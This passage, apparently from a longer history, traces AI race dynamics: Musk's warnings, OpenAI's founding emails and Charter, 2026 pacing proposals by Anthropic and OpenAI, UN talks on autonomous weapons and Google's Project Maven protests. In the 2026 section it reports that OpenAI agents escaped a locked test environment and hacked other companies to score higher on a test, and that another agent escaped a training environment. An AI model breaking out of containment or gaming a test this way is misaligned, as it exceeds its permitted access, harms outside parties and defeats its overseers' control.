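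News outlets fitted Musk's posts into existing stories. North Korea was testing nuclear weapons at the time, and KERO's *Elon Musk predicts World War III* led with Musk's view that the country "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk". HotHardware's *Elon Musk Warns That Artificial Intelligence Digital Arms Race Could Spark World War III* compared the second post to *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a military computer. SiliconANGLE's *Now, Elon Musk is predicting artificial intelligence will start World War III* (2017) called the posts scaremongering and introduced Musk as someone who had recently spoken out against killer robots.

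CNN (2017) published a more serious reading the next day. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote a Harvard report on AI and national security, argued that Musk was right about states pursuing AI superiority, and that security leaders in the United States and China increasingly shared Putin's view. But he argued this on military grounds, expecting AI to transform warfare as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had. Allen thus gave a definite meaning to Putin's "leader in this sphere" and Musk's "AI superiority", which neither man had defined.

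Musk had put China first in his post, although he was answering an article about Putin. In July, China's government had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A country that leads in AI could presumably build better weapons and might also be first to general AI, so foreigners could read the plan as a challenge in whichever race worried them most. Allen interpreted it in military terms. In private, some people went further and claimed that China had a project to build general AI.

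### One speaker, several warnings

Musk's statements over these years are worth setting in order, because he was the best-known voice on every one of these subjects:

- **2014:** Musk warns that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and probably humanity's "biggest existential threat".
- **January 2015:** He signs the safety letter and gives $10 million for research.
- **July 2015:** He signs the weapons letter and tells his followers: "If you're against a military AI arms race, please sign this open letter."
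- **July 2017:** He tells American state governors that people should be really concerned about the most advanced AI, and also calls AI the greatest risk facing civilisation.
- **August 2017:** Conn's article on companies quotes him on why they have to keep racing. In the same month he joins a letter to the UN about autonomous weapons.
- **September 2017:** He predicts that competition between states will probably cause a third world war.

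Someone can consistently believe that AI might escape control, that armies should not have killer robots and that states may fight over the lead in AI. But these concerns call for different remedies, and a casual follower of the news would have heard Musk repeat for three years that AI was extremely dangerous, with the details changing each time.

In July 2015, Musk was careful to put "military" in front of "AI arms race", but he was less careful when he spoke to the governors. He complained that people would not know how to react to the danger of AI until they saw "robots going down the street killing people", because the danger seemed so "ethereal". He was using an image associated with the weapons campaign to make the danger of general AI vivid, and his audience could reasonably have concluded that the robots in the street were the danger he meant.

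### How the warnings came together

In 2015, the two warnings were linked mainly by the famous people who had backed both. Of the first 36 English headlines about the weapons letter on the campaign's list, 27 name Musk or Hawking. Only two openly suggest a machine uprising, the Live Science one and BuzzFeed's "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want To Save Us From The Terminators". Editors were therefore selling the letter mainly on the two men's fame rather than as science fiction. The men's earlier warnings then had to be explained to readers, which brought superintelligence into a story about weapons. ZME Science (2015) mixed up the two men, crediting Hawking with the "biggest existential threat" line that the New York Times attributes to Musk.

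This kind of confusion comes with publicity. The researchers who signed the letter knew much more about AI than Hawking did, but their names alone would not have produced hundreds of articles in a few weeks. The organisers probably thought the publicity was worth the confusion.

The shared phrase was a weaker influence at first, though it lasted longer. The letter and the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman paper both used "AI arms race", but few newspaper readers will have seen the two together. The phrase became more influential once it was used without the word "military", as in the BBC's headline. By September 2017, HotHardware could call a contest between countries for leadership a "digital arms race" without needing to explain the term.

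The race for national leadership in AI also joined the two warnings, because better chips and more skilled engineers help a country develop both autonomous weapons and general AI. It is therefore a plausible inference from Putin's sentence to either race. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. After that, people who worried about weapons and people who worried about superintelligence could both point to a head of state who seemed to confirm their fears.

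The inference often fails, though, and Russia is an example. Nadibaidze finds that Russia's armed forces are better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at using machine learning. A country can thus compete seriously in military robots while being well behind in AI as a whole, and even further from general AI, which in these years was mainly the aim of a few private laboratories.

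## OpenAI and the race to general AI, 2015 to 2018

While Elon Musk was warning the public about AI, he was also funding a laboratory that hoped to build general AI. On 11 December 2015, he, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit that promised to spread the benefits of AI widely. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. In them, the founders wrote about a race against Google in 2015, and by 2017 they were also writing about China.

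### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The exchange appears in the *OpenAI email archives*, which a member of the forum LessWrong compiled from the court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases.

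Google owned DeepMind, the leading laboratory working on general AI. According to TechCentral.ie, Musk told a court in 2026 that he had wanted to counterbalance Google's dominance, and the early emails support that claim.

Another competitor does not necessarily make the outcome safer, even if somebody is bound to build general AI. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, extra teams usually raise the risk, and Altman could have concluded that people should help the most careful existing team instead. His case depended on who would control the result. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide the doubtful cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. That is a small group to decide for the world, but its members would not have owed any shareholders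 a profit.

Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But OpenAI had to compete from its first day. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He later testified that he had given $38 million. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

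One reader of the archive argues that OpenAI greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. OpenAI probably did have that effect, although Facebook was already spending heavily on AI and nobody knows how long DeepMind would otherwise have stayed alone in the lead.

### Would openness prevent dominance?

OpenAI publicly proposed to counter the danger of one company controlling AI by giving the technology away. In his draft of the announcement, Altman wrote that AI should extend individual human wills and "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". In March 2016, Brockman explained in notes for a magazine's fact checker that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

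This argument covers an owner who misuses AI, but not a builder who loses control of it. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court exhibits told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to a blog post, "Should AI be open?", which had made the case two weeks earlier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, summarised the objection for his colleagues. If AI improves explosively once it reaches a certain level, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one.

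Sutskever did not dispute this. He replied that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that everyone should see the science. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange as evidence that Musk had never expected the company to open-source general AI.

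Openness can also speed up a race even if every developer has good intentions. When laboratories share their methods, the differences in skill between them shrink, so cutting corners becomes more effective and a careful developer loses the lead that would have let it pause for extra safety work. But a team that expects to share in the winner's technology has less reason to fear losing, and so is less tempted to cut corners. The founders did not weigh these effects against each other in their emails.

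OpenAI's plan to start open and become more closed has some support in the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which openness helps most while nobody knows what will work. But the plan fits badly with Brockman's argument that many equal agents would balance one another, because that balance matters most once AI is powerful, and by then OpenAI intended to share less.

### What the founders feared in private

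In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders realised that building general AI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. On 12 July, nineteen months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote that it needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, have the best results in the field each year, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. OpenAI was now seeking a lead that others could not match, although it had wanted to keep AI out of the hands of the few.

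Nine days later, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He apparently feared that China would steal OpenAI's work, not that it would develop general AI first on its own. Brockman agreed entirely and set out a path in three stages. OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, add a for-profit company that made hardware in 2018, and then become a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. Tomasik had expected the US military to confiscate such a project from a company, but Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was considering offering it to the government.

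The founders then fell out over who would control the for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive, and he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control". On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told him that these terms would give him a path to absolute control over general AI. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later.

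The letter describes what Bostrom called the political problem, an obedient AI in the wrong hands. People who fear this have a strong motive to race, because if a rival's success means dictatorship, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to an enmity close to 1. The emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted a dictatorship, and one reader of the archive called the worry strange because Hassabis's values appear to be ordinary humanist ones.

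On 31 January 2018, Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with a plan for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He may well have been sincere, but he also expected a reputation for caution to help OpenAI compete. Musk resigned as co-chair in February.

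OpenAI (2024) released many of these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to answer Musk's lawsuit, so the company chose what suited its defence. The dictatorship letter is still good evidence of what the founders thought, because it also appears in the court exhibits and is unflattering to OpenAI. In it, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether general AI was truly his main motivation.

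### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" in China

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article about Altman in the New Yorker, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* They discussed it the following week with Lawfare's Kate Klonick (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026). Part of the article is about what Altman told the US government while Musk and Brockman were writing about China.

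In several meetings from 2017 on, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When they asked how he knew, he said, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that he promised evidence but never supplied it, and that the officials who looked into the claim found no such project. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, attributes this finding to a single official, who said the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The finding may therefore depend on one person's inquiry.

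Altman made the claim that there was a secret project, so it was up to him to support it, although failing to find such a project does not prove that there was none. He also had a financial interest in the claim. China's published plan of July 2017 was about leading in AI as a whole, including its use in farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. A listener could mistake this plan for a crash programme for general AI only by confusing the race for national leadership in AI with the race to build general AI. Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in May 2015, for the laboratory he wanted to start.

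According to Kanchwala, he stressed urgency and national competition when he spoke to officials, and the need for careful, internationally coordinated development when he spoke to people worried about safety. Someone could believe both. But Bostrom had pointed out that fear of a rival is enough to start a race, and an official who believes that China has a head start will be less willing to wait for coordination, even if the head start is imaginary.

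### The countries plan

Also in 2017, OpenAI's executives discussed what staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, had suggested ways to avoid an arms race over AI, such as an international body through which laboratories would cooperate on safety. Landymore reports that Brockman instead suggested that OpenAI could make money by getting rival powers such as China and Russia to bid for its technology. Hedley understood the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

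Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI, and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, the countries might all have preferred to keep their money, but none could risk being the one that didn't pay.

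OpenAI calls this account ridiculous. It says in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks that might encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, maintains that the plan was real and popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

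Both sides could be describing some of the same conversations. If every major power paid for one laboratory and all of them shared the results, that would be cooperation, and probably safer than several national projects. A country that didn't pay would have little to fear if it got the benefits anyway, but in a bidding war it would be shut out while its rivals gained. Clark's description fits the bidding war, and so does the staff's reaction, since people seldom threaten to resign over a vague proposal for international cooperation. The company's version is hard to accept in full, but the plan never got beyond discussion, so it is better evidence of how the company's leaders thought than of what they would have done.

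### The Charter of April 2018

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The next day, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that the company was now "all-in on AGI". The Charter has four parts, and a race is relevant to all of them.

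The first part commits OpenAI to using its influence over general AI for everyone's benefit. ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises it as a commitment to avoid harm and undue concentration of power. This commitment publicly expresses the fear of an "AGI dictatorship".

The best-known passage is in the second part, on long-term safety. OpenAI says it is concerned about the late stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Racing to the Precipice* raises the same concern, but OpenAI limits it to the "late-stage" period, which leaves the company free to compete hard until then. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building general AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

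The promise takes effect only under several conditions:

- **The rival's values:** The project must be "value-aligned". The Charter does not define this, and OpenAI's founders had written privately that the head of DeepMind might create a dictatorship. The promise was thus least likely to cover the rival most likely to be ahead.
- **The rival's caution:** It must also be "safety-conscious", which is equally undefined.
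- **The order:** It must be close to success before OpenAI is. Two laboratories that each believe they are slightly ahead would both carry on.
- **The trigger:** The Charter's example is a project that is more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements.

The Charter does not specify who estimates the chance of success. In practice OpenAI would judge its rival's progress, its rival's character and its own position, and it would have a stake in all three judgments. A rival that kept its progress secret could not easily get OpenAI's help, even if it qualified for it.

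The promise could still reduce enmity, because a company that intends to keep it regards a careful rival's success as almost as good as its own. Even a one-sided promise can help, because in the public-information version of the 2013 model the runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. The leader that was 0.2 ahead chose a safety level of only 0.2 at full enmity. If the runner-up's enmity fell to 0.2, that leader could choose complete safety. The leader also has a new reason to be careful, since only a careful project gets OpenAI's help. All of this depends on the leader believing the promise, and vague conditions make it harder to believe.

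The promise was also easy to make in 2018. Brockman was telling potential donors and investors that general AI could arrive within ten years, so the two-year trigger seemed a long way off. The promise was therefore weak evidence of what anyone would do later, as was early support for Bostrom's common good principle.

The third part, on technical leadership, partly works against the second. OpenAI wrote that to influence how general AI affects society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A company could follow both parts by racing until the last two years and then stopping. But a second laboratory at the cutting edge reduces the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. By the time OpenAI stepped aside, it would already have added to the competitive pressure it wanted to reduce.

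In the last part, OpenAI promises to cooperate with other institutions but warns that safety and security concerns will lead it to publish less of its research. This made public what Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016.

The Charter does not mention a race between countries. Nine days after its publication, Clark (2018) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives on ethics, the workforce, and ways to measure and forecast AI. He said success in these areas would help to keep the United States "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI". The statement is mild, and most witnesses before Congress would say something similar, but it shows how readily OpenAI could appeal to American competitiveness soon after speaking for humanity in the Charter.

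### What became of the promise

OpenAI, which began as a competitor to Google, has never stepped aside for a rival. Several of its people later started competitors. Dario Amodei and other former staff founded Anthropic, where Clark now works, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

By Altman's forecasts, the trigger is now close. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes him as saying that general AI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, just over two years after the end of 2026. But the promise applies only if somebody else is ahead, and the leading American companies are now too close together to tell who is.

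In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left out the Charter's promise to step aside. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a 180-degree shift, because the new text omits the promise and implicitly puts staying competitive first. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* counts two mentions of general AI in the new principles, compared with twelve in the Charter. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI seems to have let the promise lapse without publicly withdrawing it, which leaves a rival with little reason to rely on it.

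### Pacing proposals in November 2026

The companies returned to the subject after the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test.

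On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly so that Anthropic could better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

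Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

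Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that laboratories must share the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. In September, the company paused work on its strongest models after one of its agents escaped from a training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

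| | The Charter's promise | Anthropic's delay | OpenAI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer gives up | Its own attempt to be first | At least six weeks | Passing a limit before its safeguards are ready |
| What has to happen first | A careful rival gets close to general AI | Nothing | Laboratories agree on the limits |
| Who judges | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Carried out by December 2026 | No | Under way | No |

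The Charter's commitment was the most demanding, since a developer would have had to leave the race and put its staff to work for a competitor. Neither 2026 proposal would require anyone to leave. Anthropic's delay is a much smaller sacrifice, but rivals can see it happening, so it is better evidence of intent than a promise about an event that may never come. OpenAI's limits would be the most effective if every laboratory accepted them, because nobody would have to fall behind to be careful. But as long as the limits are not quantified and nobody checks compliance, they are closer to the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety than to an agreement.

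Amodei's strategy has the same tension as the Charter's clause on technical leadership. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing rivals to adopt the same practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and so draws others into the race. The objection is strong if, as Mowshowitz believes, the example is not good enough. Amodei's best reply is that competitors would race anyway, as Altman assumed Google would in 2015.

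Competition between states also limits how far the companies will slow down. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On those figures, four to eight delays of six weeks would use up the lead if China kept going. He therefore also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

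## Treaty talks, Project Maven and the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

Companies racing to build general AI can try to restrain one another, but the competitors in the weapons race are militaries. AI researchers who wanted to stop that race therefore had to persuade governments to sign a treaty or refuse to work on the weapons. They tried both in 2017 and 2018. Some of the best-known people involved, including Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, were also trying to build general AI.

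### The founders' letter to the UN

In December 2016, the CCW's members agreed to replace their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its first meeting, scheduled for 21 August 2017, was cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. Toby Walsh had prepared a second open letter for the meeting and released it anyway, at that year's IJCAI conference in Melbourne.

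The 2017 letter came from the founders and heads of AI and robotics companies, whereas researchers had led the 2015 letter. Fortune (2017) counted 116 of these founders and heads, in 26 countries that included China and Russia. Until then, according to the Future of Life Institute, only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asked governments to work hard at "finding means to prevent an arms race in these weapons" and to protect civilians from their misuse, but it did not use the word "ban". The press release did ask for a ban, as Fortune noticed, and so did the headline of Conn's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017). The letter's milder wording let a company head who preferred regulation sign, much as Asilomar's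 Principle 18 had. The letter was more useful in practice than the principle, because the founders addressed it to a particular body that was about to meet and offered that body their engineers' advice.

Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed for DeepMind. Marek Rosa signed for GoodAI, which had held the Prague workshop on avoiding a race to general AI three months earlier. Musk signed as the head of SpaceX and Tesla, and nobody on the published list signed for OpenAI.

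### The first formal meeting and a film

The expert group finally met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. At an event during the meeting, campaigners showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute had made with Stuart Russell. In it, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries just enough explosive to pierce a skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians, as well as students who have shared a political video.

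The film follows the 2015 letter's argument. Newspaper stories about the letter had featured the Terminator, and the film gave viewers who had seen those stories a picture that matched the letter's text. The Future of Life Institute has since adopted "slaughterbots" as a name for the weapons themselves.

Paul Scharre objected in IEEE Spectrum that the plot needs several unlikely things to happen together. Governments would have to mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds, fail to develop defences, and then let terrorists get hold of thousands of them. The objection is fair about terrorists, but weaker if a government uses the drones on its own citizens, who have no air defences.

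### What the main powers wanted in 2018

Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reports that 26 countries supported some type of ban by April 2018, up from 19 at the end of 2016. Most of them had no prospect of leading a weapons race, with the exception of China.

China's diplomats wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and they defined such weapons as ones that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want a weapon like that. China could therefore support a ban and keep working on nearly everything that worried the campaigners.

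The United States opposed a treaty and argued, as Ronald Arkin did, that autonomy could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Russia considered it too early to regulate weapons that did not yet exist. Britain said it had no plans to build autonomous weapons, but it defined them as machines that understand their commander's intentions, which no machine did at the time. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration.

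The expert group met again in August 2018. A speaker for the Future of Life Institute read out most of the 2015 letter and a few lines from the founders' letter, which by then had 137 signers. Delegates agreed on a list of possible guiding principles but did not agree to negotiate, so the institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018) is slightly too harsh in recording that the meeting reached no conclusions. In September 2019, foreign ministers in an alliance led by France and Germany endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons. A campaigner quoted by Human Rights Watch (2019) welcomed it as a step towards an "inevitable treaty".

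### How one state can stop a treaty

The CCW decides by consensus, so each of its 128 members has a veto. States that want a treaty must keep weakening the text until the last objector accepts it. An objector therefore only has to wait, whereas under majority voting it would have to win over other states.

Campaigners have done much better in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it adopted a second by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. The United States supported the first but opposed a third in 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the second led to a separate UN meeting in New York in May 2025. More than 120 countries now support negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

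The proposals are also clearer than they were in 2015. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported that in October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) describes the treaty's likely two-tier form. States would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate.

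Whether a weapon would "target people" is a much better test than whether it is "offensive", the term used in the 2015 letter. It would cover the sentry gun on the Korean border, which is defensive but shoots at people, and exclude a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. "Meaningful human control" remains vague. The guide's answer is that states opened negotiations on cluster munitions before they had agreed on a definition.

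### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on states to open treaty negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference two months later. Six governments sponsored the forum with the Red Cross, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. The institute described this as the first such call by government leaders.

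Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed negotiations. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the week:

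| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate"; a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
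| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

At each step, the majority had to choose between a slightly worse text and no agreement. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday, and its delegates reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised them to accept any negotiations. The final text again requires consensus, so any state can also block whatever the talks produce by 2028.

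Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account relies partly on talk in the corridors, but news agencies confirm its main points. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to Løvold, both countries weakened the text during the week, but all the objections he reports from the last few hours came from Russia.

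Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States had been discussing the subject since 2014 and agreed to discuss it for two more years, which seems like little progress.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had already called the CCW process "a dead end" in Computer Weekly. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves, as other states did over landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States would probably stay out. A treaty without them could still stop factories and dealers in a hundred or more countries from selling the weapons, which would help limit the black market that the 2015 signers feared, but it would do much less to limit competition between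 the largest militaries.

### Project Maven

Nobody needs Russia's consent to refuse a contract. In 2018, employees of Google tried to make their company refuse one.

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017. The department's 1,100 drones recorded more video than analysts could review, and it wanted software to recognise objects in the images, partly to improve the targeting of strikes on the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September through another firm, and the public found out in March 2018. Google's executives played it down as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

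Analysts looked at what Maven's software had marked, and people decided whether to strike, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Google described its contribution as "non-offensive". The employees who protested objected more broadly that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", The Washington Times (2018) reported.

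Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by early April. By June the number had passed 4,000, and about a dozen people had resigned. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would finish the contract in March 2019 and not seek another. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her as saying that it had always been an 18-month contract. But Google had been expecting $250 million a year, so it was not planning to leave after 18 months, and the protest very probably changed its decision. However, Greene's division was still pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions,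 and the company had not ruled out other military work with AI.

### Google's principles and the July pledge

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It said it would keep working with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

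The principles applied to all weapons, including those a soldier aims and fires, but Google alone would decide what they covered. They don't make clear whether they rule out the work that prompted them, Project Maven, because software that labels drone video mainly saves analysts' time but also helps to choose whom to bomb. Google also wrote that it was willing to adapt its approach over time, which left room to change the promise.

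On 18 July, at the next IJCAI conference, in Stockholm, Max Tegmark announced a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its signers promised not to take part in or support developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. They presented the pledge as a substitute for laws that did not yet exist, and asked governments to pass such laws.

The Future of Life Institute counted over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories at the launch. By the UN meeting in August there were nearly 240 organisations and more than 3,000 individuals, and the total has since reached 5,218, according to the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). The identity of the signatories matters more than their number. The organisations include the Sisters of St. Francis and an institute of scientific meditation, which gave up little business by signing. Google, Amazon,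 Microsoft and OpenAI are not on the list.

Google DeepMind, which had more to give up by signing, signed as an organisation, and its three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, also signed as individuals. Hassabis and 21 of his staff had also signed the 2015 letter, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). One of the leading laboratories in the race to general AI had therefore promised not to take part in the weapons race. Musk signed too, five months after leaving OpenAI's board.

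The pledge was still narrow. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) pointed out that DeepMind could go on working for the military, and could even build image software like Maven's. The three refusals of 2018 therefore covered very different amounts of work:

| | What it excluded | Would it have excluded Maven? |
|---|---|---|
| The employees' demand, April | All "warfare technology" | Yes |
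| Google's principles, June | Weapons, and technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help to | Arguable |
| The pledge, July | Lethal autonomous weapons | No |

### Would somebody else build them?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin defended working with the Pentagon. According to Hogarth's *AI Nationalism*, he thought it was better for peace if the world's militaries were intertwined with international companies like Google than if they dealt only with nationalistic defence contractors. On this view, if a careful company refuses, a less careful one does the work or a rival state whose engineers cannot refuse takes the lead, so the refusal does not prevent the weapon.

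The first half of that prediction came true for Maven. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, the most important of which became the data company Palantir. Google's employees had anticipated the point in their letter. They answered only that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work "any less risky for Google", which addresses the company's reputation but not whether refusing would save anyone.

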